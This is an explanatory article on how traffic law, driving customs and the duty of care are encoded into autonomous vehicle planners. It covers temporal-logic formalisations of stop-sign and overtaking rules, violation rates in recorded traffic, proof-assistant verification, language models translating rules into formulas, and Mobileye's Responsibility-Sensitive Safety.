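# Encoding traffic law and driving norms in autonomous vehicle planners

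## What a driving planner does and which rules bind it

An autonomous vehicle is a car that software can steer, accelerate and brake for all or part of a trip. The planner is the part of that software that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Engineers usually either write the rules of the road into the planner as formulas and thresholds or train a neural network to learn them from recorded driving. Few planners process the text of traffic laws, but police, courts and regulators still judge the car's driving by those laws, which legislatures wrote for human drivers.

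### One approach to an all-way stop

Most of the difficulty arises within a few seconds at an all-way stop, an intersection with a stop sign on every approach. Suppose a car is heading north towards one in California while another car approaches from the right. Engineers have traditionally split driving into stages, each passing its output to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual chain as perception, prediction, planning and control, with an earlier step that places the car on a map.

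Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks out where the car can drive. At a stop sign, it has to find both the sign and the place to stop. *Section 22450* of the California Vehicle Code (2024) requires a driver to stop at the limit line if there is one, otherwise before the near crosswalk, and if there is neither, at the entrance to the intersecting roadway. *Section 377* of the California Vehicle Code (2011) defines a limit line as a solid white line 12 to 24 inches wide. If the paint has worn away and perception detects no line, the planner may stop the car in the wrong place.

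Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) point out in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that many prediction models assume other drivers obey the law. This assumption usually holds at red lights but is less reliable at stop signs, where many drivers roll through.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the three usual steps of planning. Path planning picks the route, in this case straight on. Behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre (stop, wait or go). Motion planning turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. The car must be physically able to drive the trajectory, and the passengers must be able to tolerate it.

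The planner applies right-of-way rules at the behaviour step. *Section 21800*, as reproduced by PocketLaw, requires a driver to yield to any vehicle that has already entered the intersection from another road. If two vehicles enter at the same time and every approach has a stop sign, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right, according to the Humboldt County Codes. So if the two cars would otherwise enter together, the northbound car should let the other one go. The control step then converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The chain repeats many times a second, so the car can still abandon a decision to go after it has started moving.

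### Hand-written parts and learned drivers

In the older style of system, people write the planner's rules. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025), a typical example, assigns everyone at a four-way stop a right-of-way grade and converts the grades into numbers between −1 and 1. A pedestrian on the crosswalk gets the highest grade, and a car farther from its stop line than the planner's own car gets a low one. An engineer can read such a rule and dispute it. For instance, distance from the line in effect stands in for order of arrival, which fails when the nearer car is much slower.

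Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a long-tail problem in which the range of situations on the road has no practical limit, and engineers can spend years adding rules for rare cases that people handle without thinking.

A learned driver plans with a neural network trained on examples or rewards. In the most thorough version, which the industry calls end-to-end, the network takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or the steering and acceleration directly. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, training commonly has two phases. In imitation learning, the network learns to predict what human drivers did. In reinforcement learning, it then drives, often in simulation, and receives rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins or correct yielding. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code in version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD),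 released in 2024.

A learned planner can be built without an explicit rule for stop signs. The car stops because drivers in the training data stopped, or because stopping earned a reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained a driver without any explicit reward for yielding at stop lines, then tested it on a map of Tartu in Estonia. In 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, the reverse of what one would expect. Hiding the stop lines from the network changed its yielding in only one scenario. Commercial developers do train for compliance, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that a planner may not learn a rule that is missing from its training signal.

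The contrast between the two styles is easy to exaggerate. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, says that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded and that many systems given that label keep considerable internal structure. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls it at least an exaggeration to describe Waymo, the robotaxi company, as the hand-written system and Tesla as the learned one, as people often do. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company uses a large learned model to generate trajectories but keeps explicit representations of objects and roads, against which separate software can check the trajectories.

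### Law, custom and reasonable care

Three kinds of rule bind the car at the all-way stop, and they differ in how far anyone has written them down.

Written traffic law is the most definite kind of rule. Section 22450 specifies an action and a place, so an observer with a video can usually tell whether a driver complied.

Driving customs fill gaps in the statute and sometimes contradict it. Most drivers would say that cars cross a four-way stop in order of arrival, although the California provisions above depend on which car has entered the intersection. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* describes a practice it calls "piggybacking", in which a driver goes out of turn by taking advantage of the priority that a car ahead has established. Other drivers accept this even though it breaks the order-of-arrival rule.

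How far to edge forward at an intersection is also a matter of custom. Drivers who arrive at about the same time creep forward a little to show that they mean to go. The ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* recounts that in 2009 Google's test car got stuck at a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely. Google later worked on letting its cars inch forward.

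The problem has persisted despite that fix. Barry Brown, who films self-driving cars in American traffic, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that they stop, take a very long time to decide, and then sometimes start at the same moment as another car, which makes them stop again. Manas and colleagues note that a car might wait forever if it never nudges forward, but may be committing a violation if it creeps too early. Copying local habits does not solve the problem either, because those habits vary. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites sociologists who found that following distance, merging and right of way all have informal regional norms, and that some crashes happen because drivers from different groups interpret the same situation differently.

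The third kind of rule is the general duty to drive with reasonable care, the standard courts use to decide whether a driver was negligent. It applies even where no specific rule does, and it contains no numbers. Some statutes include parts of this duty. For example, at a stop sign where cross traffic has none, California's *Vehicle Code section 21802* requires a driver to keep yielding until they can proceed "with reasonable safety". A jury can decide after a crash whether a gap was big enough, but a planner needs the answer beforehand, in metres or seconds. The best-known attempt to supply one is Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formula for reasonable care.

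*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what people expect drivers to do from what they think drivers ought to do. For example, people expect some speeding but still think drivers should travel at a safe speed, anchored by the posted limit. Where the two differ, the paper bases good driving mainly on what drivers ought to do. Most of its lead authors work at Waymo, so this is partly a developer's view of the standard its own product should meet, but the distinction explains why "drive like the average human" is a poor specification.

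California has partly addressed conflicts between traffic law and care. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires manufacturers to certify that their technology is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code and local rules, except when a departure is necessary to enhance the safety of occupants or other road users. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues interpret this exception as recognition that road rules can conflict with safety. The regulation does not specify how software should recognise when a departure is necessary.

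### Where a rule can sit

Take the rule that the car must not enter while another vehicle is crossing its path. Engineers can put it in any of several places:

- As a hard constraint, it is a condition that every trajectory must meet, and the planner throws out any that does not.
- As a cost term, it adds a penalty to a trajectory's score, which other advantages such as saving time can outweigh.
- As a safety filter, it belongs to a separate check that overrides the planner when its choice breaks the condition.
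- In training data, it takes the form of examples of drivers waiting their turn, or of rewards for doing so.
- As text, it reaches the model in words.

Real systems combine these approaches. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a learned driver with a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Using the text of the law is newer. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system in which software retrieves the relevant law, such as the one on school buses with flashing lights, and a language model interprets it to advise the planner.

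Where a planner encodes a rule determines how the rule can fail. If the rule is a cost term, a large enough benefit elsewhere in the score can outweigh it. Hard constraints can't be outweighed, but a planner with too many of them may find no acceptable trajectory and stay stopped at the line, much as Google's car did.

### Who answers for a violation

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and needs no human to take over.

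A Level 2 system can look very much like Level 4 from the passenger seat. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) will drive an entire trip, including intersections, but because it is a Level 2 system, the human remains responsible at all times for the driving, including obeying traffic law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, states this in opening an investigation into the system (NHTSA, 2025). The driver therefore gets the ticket if the car rolls past a stop sign.

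A Level 4 car has no driver to ticket. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin, Texas. California's Assembly Bill 1777 lets police cite the manufacturer (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Another California law, due to apply from 2028, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*). The traffic rules stay roughly the same, but responsibility shifts from a person who made one mistake to a company whose software may repeat the mistake in every car it runs.

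### State traffic law and federal defect law

In the United States, the states write traffic law and license drivers. Some also license driverless fleets. California's DMV, for example, issues permits to test and deploy them. The federal government regulates the vehicle as a product. NHTSA acts against defects that create an unreasonable risk to safety, and it sets equipment standards. One of these standards requires a brake pedal, but Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the requirement for highly automated cars.

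That split made sense when a person drove the vehicle, but a planner is both the driver and part of the vehicle. If it runs a red light, it breaks state law, and its software may also be defective under federal law. The federal government has begun to move further into the states' territory. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

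For now, NHTSA works mainly through investigations, which proceed in stages. An investigation may begin with owner complaints, crash reports that manufacturers must file, or press coverage. The public can also file defect petitions, which the agency must grant or deny. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with three video links as evidence. In October, it opened a review of the petition covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

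In the next stage, a preliminary evaluation, the agency gauges how often the problem occurs and how dangerous it is. The FSD investigation began at this stage in October 2025. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas and was based initially on 58 reported incidents, 14 of them crashes or fires, with 23 injuries. The most common reports were of cars entering intersections against a red light and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so investigators suspected the fault might be repeatable. Because the human is legally the driver, NHTSA's central question was whether the system does these things so unexpectedly that an attentive person has no time to stop it.

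If the evidence supports the concern, the agency can move to an engineering analysis, with more detailed testing and data, and then ask the manufacturer for a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can order one after giving the company a chance to respond. Companies often recall vehicles earlier, voluntarily.

A recall is a manufacturer's formal report and remedy of a safety defect. The remedy can be an over-the-air software update that an owner may hardly notice, but the company must still tell NHTSA what the defect is, which vehicles have it and how it will fix them. Tesla's rolling-stop feature led to a recall of this kind in 2022. In 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles after one of its robotaxis drove onto a flooded road in Texas. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the incident among the reasons for public concern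 there. Driving into floodwater can be enough for a federal defect, even if it breaks no specific traffic law, because a careful driver would not do it.

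## Translating a traffic law into a rule a computer can check

Before a planner can use a traffic rule as a hard constraint, a cost term or a safety filter, somebody has to turn the rule into a test that software can run on a trajectory. "Stop at the limit line" is too vague to test because it leaves open how slow counts as stopped, how near the line the car has to be and how long it has to stay there. Over the past decade or so, researchers, many of them in Germany, have written parts of traffic codes as logical formulas that settle these points, a process they call formalisation. Software can use the formulas to check a planned trajectory before the car drives it, or a recording afterwards.

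### From the statute to a precise sentence

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translate traffic law in four steps. They extract the rules from legal sources, restate them precisely in ordinary language, define the yes-or-no statements the restated rules need, and combine those statements into formulas. Other projects follow roughly the same order.

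Before translating any rules, researchers choose which roads to cover. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers dual carriageways and leaves out parking, indicator signals, road signs and poor visibility. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) covers intersections but leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police officers directing traffic, and assumes that the car has a clear view of the junction. Such exclusions keep the work manageable, but they also remove much of what makes city driving hard, so a car could satisfy every formula in such a set and still drive illegally.

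The statute alone rarely gives enough detail, so researchers also use court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers. For example, Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, do not define overtaking. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 1968 that passing another car counts as overtaking even without a lane change, and Esterle and colleagues follow the court. By that definition, a driver who stays in the right lane and draws ahead of a slower car on the left has overtaken on the wrong side.

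Esterle and colleagues then split each rule into a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must do). If the law sets no condition, the premise is "always". They look up every exception, negate it and add it to the premise.

The restatement in ordinary language helps lawyers check the translation, because they can judge whether a precise sentence matches the law far more easily than whether a formula does.

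The legal description of the stop sign that Maierhofer and colleagues work from requires a driver to stop and give way. Their version requires the car to stop in front of the stop line for at least a set time before it enters the intersection, and they put the duty to give way in a separate rule. The legal description doesn't specify how long to stop, so somebody had to choose the minimum time.

### Predicates and temporal operators

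A predicate is a statement about the traffic scene that a computer can evaluate as true or false at each moment. Maierhofer and colleagues define the predicates for the stop sign on a map that divides the road into short segments, each of which can carry a stop line, a sign or a traffic light:

- *In standstill* is true when the car's speed is between −0.1 and 0.1 metres per second. The margin allows for measurement error.
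- *Stop line in front* is true when a stop line lies ahead of the car and less than 1 metre away.
- *Passing stop line* is true when the line is in front of the car now and is no longer in front at the next time step.
- *At traffic sign (stop)* is true when the car is on a road segment to which a stop sign applies.
- *Relevant traffic light* is true when a working traffic light controls the intersection ahead.

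Ordinary logic can combine predicates with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒), but it has no operators for stating that one thing must happen before another. Temporal logic adds them.

| Operator | Name | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| G p | globally | p holds now and at every later moment |
| F p | finally | p holds at some moment from now on |
| X p | next | p holds at the next time step |
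| O p | once | p has held at some moment up to now |
| p U q | until | q holds at some moment from now on, and p holds at every moment before it |
| p S q | since | q held at some past moment, and p has held since then |

The simplest version, linear temporal logic, expresses only the order of events, so it can require a vehicle to stop before entering an intersection but not to stop for three seconds. Metric temporal logic attaches a time interval to each operator, so G[0,3 s] p means p holds throughout the next three seconds. The German intersection and interstate rules use the metric version for this reason.

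### The stop-sign formula

With those pieces, the rule reads:

```
G( passing stop line ∧ at traffic sign (stop) ∧ ¬ relevant traffic light
   ⇒ O( G[0,3 s]( stop line in front ∧ in standstill ) ) )
```

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost part is true at a moment if the car stands still within a metre of the line for the next three seconds. The O part is true if there has been such a moment. The part before the arrow is true at the instant the car crosses the line at a stop sign with no working traffic light. The outer G applies the whole test at every moment of the drive. So whenever the car crosses the line at a stop sign, it must already have stood still there for three seconds.

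Maierhofer and colleagues' stop-line rule requires a car to stand still for three seconds within one metre of the line, and it counts speeds up to 0.1 metres per second as standing still. A car that stops 60 centimetres from the line and moves off after two and a half seconds fails, though few police officers would ticket the driver. A car that waits five seconds 1.4 metres from the line and then drives on also fails, as does one that creeps over the line at walking pace. The three thresholds are user-defined parameters, so another team could choose different values and still claim to have encoded the same law.

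The formula is too lenient in other respects. It doesn't require the earlier standstill to have been at the line the car is now crossing, so on a long recording, a proper stop at the first stop sign would satisfy the rule at every later one. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming a single intersection in each scene they evaluate, and they suggest that a real car could refresh the scene frequently. The one-metre window may also be too narrow for fast cars. If the line stops counting as "in front" once the bumper reaches it, and software samples the scene ten times a second, a car travelling above 36 km/h can jump the window between two samples. The software then never records it as passing the line, and the violation goes undetected.

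Rule 171 of Britain's Highway Code tells drivers at a stop sign to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) gives a formula in linear temporal logic under which the car stops at the junction *until* there is a safe gap, and the gap then lasts until the car enters. The formula sets no duration for the stop and leaves "stop" undefined. On the standard definition, "p until q" is already true if q is true now, so a car that arrives at an empty junction satisfies the formula without stopping, which the Highway Code does not allow.

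A follow-up paper, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022), models Rule 171 as a timed automaton, a diagram of states with a clock. The car moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction" to "on the junction". It can leave the middle state only after it has registered both the sign and the solid white line, spent some time there and found a safe gap. The car must now wait even at an empty junction, but the lengths of time are still symbols without values.

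### How often human drivers break the formulas

Once a rule is a formula, software can run it over recordings of real traffic. This tests the formula and shows how often human drivers violate it. The table gives the share of violations in the recorded data.

| Rule | Recorded traffic | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | German motorways | 37% of vehicles |
| Obey speed limits | German motorways | 22% of vehicles |
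| Do not brake abruptly without reason | German motorways | 5% of vehicles |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | German motorways | 0.8% of vehicles |
| Do not impede traffic flow | German motorways | 0.2% of vehicles |
| At least one motorway rule | German motorways | 63% of vehicles |
| Stand still before the line at a stop sign | Two German intersections | about 10% of vehicles |
| Merge alternately where a lane ends | Merging roads in Germany and China | about 1% of vehicles in Germany, over 2% in China |
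| Leave a safe gap behind when changing lanes | Same | about a quarter of lane changes in both countries |
| Keep a safe distance | Same | about 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |

The motorway figures come from Maierhofer and colleagues, who tested more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, each over several seconds. No vehicle broke the rules against stopping, reversing or blocking the emergency lane, but the recordings contained no situations that would have tempted a driver to break them.

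The stop-sign figure is the most misleading. A formula of the form "if A then B" is satisfied whenever A is false, so every driver who never met a stop sign counts as compliant. Maierhofer and colleagues point out that most of the vehicles in the recordings did not pass the stop sign. The violation rate among those that did must therefore have been well above 10%. Many rolled over the line at low speed, and some stopped on it or just beyond it. At the same intersections, nearly all drivers gave way when they had to.

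Esterle and colleagues address this problem by also dividing violations by the time during which the premise was true. By this measure, one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. As a share of the whole recording, the same violations are close to zero, because the study defines a lane change as a single instant.

The 37% and 8% figures for safe distance differ partly because they use different units. Maierhofer and colleagues count each vehicle that breaks the rule at any point, whereas Esterle and colleagues count the time spent breaking it. The two teams also assumed reaction times of 0.3 seconds and 1 second, and the required distance depends heavily on that choice, as the section on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety explains. A finding such as "a third of drivers tailgate" therefore depends as much on the formula as on how people drive.

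Recorded traffic is useful for finding errors in a formula. Esterle and colleagues found mistakes in their own predicates this way, and they suggest that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean an error in the formalisation. But recorded traffic cannot show that a formula is correct. If a fifth of drivers violate the speed limit formula, either the formula is too strict or those drivers were speeding, and the only way to tell is to compare the formula with the law.

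### Proofs in Isabelle

A group at the Technical University of Munich, working with lawyers in Würzburg, went further and used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues worked on the paragraph of German traffic law on overtaking. They distinguish two tasks. Codification turns the legal text into a formula but leaves terms such as "overtaking" and "safe distance" undefined. Concretisation, which they consider harder, defines those terms using positions, speeds and braking.

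They define overtaking by four moments: the car touches the lane divider, is fully in the next lane, touches the divider again on its way back, and is fully back in its own lane. They proved in Isabelle that their software detects lane changes correctly and that their test for safe distance is sound and complete. Given the assumed reaction time and braking, the test accepts every distance at which no collision can follow and rejects every other. Isabelle then generated the program code from these definitions.

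They wrote the legal duties as three formulas. When the car begins to overtake, it must be a safe distance ahead of traffic behind it in the fast lane. When it returns, it must be a safe distance ahead of the car it has passed. It must start to return exactly when there is room, which is how they interpreted the statute's "as soon as possible".

Rizaldi and colleagues tried the formulas on one simulated overtaking manoeuvre produced by a published trajectory planner. The manoeuvre met both distance rules but failed the rule about returning, because the car did not start back the instant there was room. They then weakened that rule so that the car may return *only if* there is room, and the manoeuvre passed. However, a driver who never leaves the fast lane also satisfies the weaker rule. The group notes that a logic with time bounds could allow some delay instead, which seems the better repair.

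Isabelle's guarantee covers the geometry and the braking calculations, but not the legal judgement that a following driver is "endangered" when the gap is below the safe distance. The guarantee also has a small technical limitation, because the theorems concern exact real numbers and the generated code used rounded ones for the simulated example.

Liability motivated much of this work. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi and Immler (2020) point out that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many national codes build, never defines how large a safe distance is. They add that this could leave an autonomous car liable for accidents. Rizaldi and Althoff had argued earlier, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, that a car cannot be held responsible for a collision if it provably always meets the legal requirements.

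In at least some countries, a proof that a vehicle obeyed the traffic rules would not settle who pays for a crash. Under Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, the owner of a motor vehicle that hits a pedestrian or cyclist must pay for the damage unless the accident was due to force majeure, which Dutch courts seldom accept. The owner can be liable even if the driver broke no traffic rule. A careful planner there has to anticipate other people's mistakes as well as follow the rules.

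### Vague words

Dutch traffic law has been a test case for this kind of translation since 2017, when Henry Prakken, who studies computer models of legal reasoning, examined it. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites his study when it calls conforming to traffic law far from trivial. The Dutch code is in some ways easy to translate because it is short, changes slowly and consists mostly of concrete instructions. Drivers need such instructions because they have to coordinate within seconds and cannot do so by reasoning from principles. But the code still contains vague terms. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", may use the hard shoulder only in an emergency, and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably. The overarching rule, Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, forbids any behaviour that causes danger or impedes traffic.

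Formalisers handle vague words by choosing numbers. For "endanger" at an intersection, Maierhofer and colleagues require a car that goes first to clear the other car's path at least a second before that car arrives, and a car that goes second to wait half a second after the other has left. The car must also not make the other brake, which they test by checking whether the other car decelerates at more than 1 metre per second squared while less than 15 metres behind. This test doesn't establish cause, since the other driver may brake for a different reason.

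Two teams can interpret the same phrase differently. The StVO tells drivers to travel only at a speed that lets them keep constant control of the vehicle. Esterle and colleagues read this as a requirement about tyre grip and leave it to the car's control software. A later automatic translation project by Kumar Manas and colleagues replaced such phrases with "below the maximum speed limit". That is a poor substitute on ice, where a driver can lose control at half the limit.

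The right threshold for "impeding traffic" depends heavily on the setting. In 2015 police in California pulled over a Google test car for driving at 24 miles per hour in a 35 zone while a queue built up behind it. Google had capped its speed at 25 for safety reasons. The German motorway formula counts a car as impeding traffic only when it travels at least 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, below the speed it could be doing. Google's car was only about 18 km/h under the limit, so the formula would not count it as impeding traffic. The threshold wasn't designed for city streets, but the statute doesn't require a different one there.

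Maierhofer and colleagues answer the objection that numbers distort the law by saying that traffic rules are vague because courts have to decide cases with poor evidence. An autonomous car records the scene around it precisely, so they argue that precise rules make sense for it. Their argument is persuasive for safe distance, which a court usually has to reconstruct from skid marks and witnesses. It works less well for "without good reason" or "endanger". Better measurements would not settle what these terms mean, because legislators left them open to cover situations they could not list.

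The objection is much weaker where courts have set a number. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and a German appeal court set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues use that figure for cars too because they have nothing better. Where no court has set a figure, they have to invent one. For example, the ban on passing on the right does not apply in dense traffic, but no official figure for density suits an autonomous car, so they define dense traffic as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. They hope such gaps in the law will prompt a discussion about removing the ambiguity.

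A rule can also leave the number unspecified. Alves and Schwammberger define a safe gap with a logic for space, which describes a lane as a row of adjacent stretches: the car's own space, free road, and a free stretch on the junction at least as long as some value for that car. They do not fix the value because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. This keeps the formula faithful to the law, but a planner cannot use it until someone sets the value.

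### Exceptions

Exceptions are at least as troublesome as vague words, because statutes scatter them over many paragraphs. The German ban on passing on the right has exceptions for lanes that split off, acceleration lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas, but the exception for built-up areas does not apply on motorways.

Esterle and colleagues write each exception into the premise. Their formula forbids passing on the right only if the car is not in a diverging lane, not in an acceleration lane, not in dense traffic, and either outside a built-up area or on a motorway. This works with standard software for checking temporal logic, but the formula no longer resembles the statute. A misplaced bracket around "outside a built-up area or on a motorway" would change when the rule applies. When legislators add an exception, somebody has to find every formula it affects.

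Other researchers use logics built for exceptions. In defeasible logic, a rule yields its conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it. One could write "do not pass on the right" and "in dense traffic, passing on the right is allowed" as separate rules, then state that the second overrides the first. Deontic logic adds explicit notions of obligation and permission, which suits traffic law because it consists of duties with permitted exceptions. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* describes how Bhuiyan combined the two logics to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. The program had to decide whether it was safe to overtake in a series of simulated scenarios, and experts in the field interpreted the same simulations to provide a reliable baseline for its answers.

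This approach is attractive because the encoded rules keep the law's structure. Dutch traffic law, for instance, states general rules and exceptions separately, gives traffic signs priority over general rules, and gives police officers' instructions priority over both. An engineer can copy that structure directly, and a lawyer can compare the result with the statute line by line. The section on ranking rules covers how to choose which rule gives way when the law sets no priority.

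Open-ended exceptions are the hard case for both approaches. Article 5 of the Dutch act forbids causing danger, so it in effect suspends any other rule when obeying that rule would be dangerous. No list of negated exceptions can cover every such situation. Defeasible logic can express the exception in one line ("if obeying this rule would cause danger, the rule gives way"), but the hard part is then defining a predicate that identifies danger.

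Some exceptions arise from road conditions that the text of the law doesn't mention. Alves and Schwammberger give the examples of a broken traffic light and a sign hidden by dirt or graffiti, where a car that follows its formulas exactly might stop forever. They also plan to use model checking, in which software explores every possible sequence of states, to find rules that contradict each other, such as the duty to stop at a red light and the green arrow that lets drivers turn on red. The German intersection rules already include the arrow as an exception in the red-light formula, which is a simple fix once someone has noticed the conflict.

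Prakken's study of Dutch law also raises a more basic objection, that traffic rules should guide an autonomous car without fully governing it. Drivers sometimes break a rule in ways that everyone accepts, such as crossing a solid line to get round a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. The formalisers can largely agree, since a formula only determines whether a trajectory breaks the rule. Whether the planner may choose that trajectory anyway depends on where in the system engineers put the formula. Even a car that learns to drive from examples needs some exact statement of the law that people can test it against.

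### Language models as translators

Translating traffic law this way takes a lot of expert time. In their survey, Manas and colleagues call encoding an entire traffic code arduous and note that researchers usually begin with a subset, such as motorway driving. They also report that the US Federal Highway Administration began work in 2021 on a prototype database of traffic regulations for autonomous vehicles. The time required raises the question of whether a language model could do the translating.

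In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) tested this on 50 traffic rules, mainly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention, each paired with a correct formula in metric temporal logic. The model receives an instruction, a list of the permitted operators and two worked examples, then translates a new rule. In one version the examples show only the rule and the formula, while in the other they also show how to break the sentence into parts, find a predicate for each and decide how to join them. The team had the model translate each rule five times and took the majority answer.

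| Model | Correct with reasoning shown | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| StarCoder | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Bloomz | 22.9% | 10.4% |

An older translation tool, nl2ltl, scored 29.2% on a simplified version of the task that left out time limits. The percentages fit a small test set of 48 rules, presumably the 50 minus the two worked examples, so GPT-4's best score means 35 correct translations. The models are also old (the GPT-4 version dates from March 2023), and today's would very likely score higher.

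GPT-4's formulas were always syntactically valid. Most of its mistakes were wrong connectives, such as "and" for "or" or a misplaced "if … then", and wrong predicates were the next most common. One test rule concerns giving way to pedestrians and cyclists "at roundabouts and crossroads". The "and" has to be translated as "or", since no car is at both at once, and only the two GPT models did this. Such mistakes are dangerous because the formula still looks correct. A rule that applies only when the car is at both a roundabout and a crossroads would never apply, so a check on recorded traffic would report full compliance.

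Accuracy was lower outside road traffic. The method translated three of six rules for ships correctly. On 810 drone instructions, translated into the simpler linear temporal logic, GPT-4 reached 57.9% with seven examples, while a smaller model that other researchers had trained for the task reached 69.4%.

The test also left out the work that takes the most legal judgement, which is interpreting vague terms and searching case law for numbers. Manas and colleagues had already edited the rules to remove ambiguity, replacing "constant control" with a speed limit, and had merged provisions that refer to one another. To check trajectories with the translated rules, the team also had to write functions themselves that link each predicate to the data describing the scene. They present TR2MTL as an assistant whose drafts a person corrects, arguing that editing a formula is easier than writing one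 from scratch.

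## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formula for reasonable care

The duty of reasonable care, unlike the stop-sign rule, has no precise text to translate, yet it governs many of a planner's moment-to-moment decisions, such as how closely to follow the car ahead and when to pull out. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a way to put numbers on this duty, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Mobileye presents RSS as a way to digitise the implicit rules of driving. It says that a car can easily follow explicit rules, such as stopping at a stop sign, though the stop-sign formula suggests that even those take some work to encode.

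Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three requirements for an interpretation of the legal duty of care. It must agree with how people understand the duty. It must leave the car agile enough to be useful, because an overcautious car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Engineers must also be able to prove that the car complies, which could be very hard if a harmless-looking action could lead, through a long chain of events, to a crash that is the car's fault.

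Responsibility-Sensitive Safety aims for a car that never causes a crash and is careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not promise that the car will never crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on every side, cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. The only way to rule that out is not to drive.

### The case against counting miles

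Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the alternative of driving many miles and comparing the crash record with that of human drivers, because it would take too many miles. They put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. Showing that a car does as well would take more than a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They think society will demand a machine a thousand times safer, which raises the figure to a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, express this as 1,000 people driving day and night for 114 years.

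Even driving that far would not establish a car's true accident rate. A car that causes an average of one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one, so its record could look the same as that of a car that never causes any. And if engineers change a line of the planner's code, they have to start the test again, because the change may have introduced a new fault.

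*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that RAND researchers had made a similar statistical point in 2016. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, nearly seven times the distance that Mobileye's researchers calculated was needed to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Their figure of 30 billion miles depends on their choice of a thousandfold improvement, and a less demanding target would require far fewer miles. Their point about software changes still holds, since Waymo's cars did not drive all those miles with the same software.

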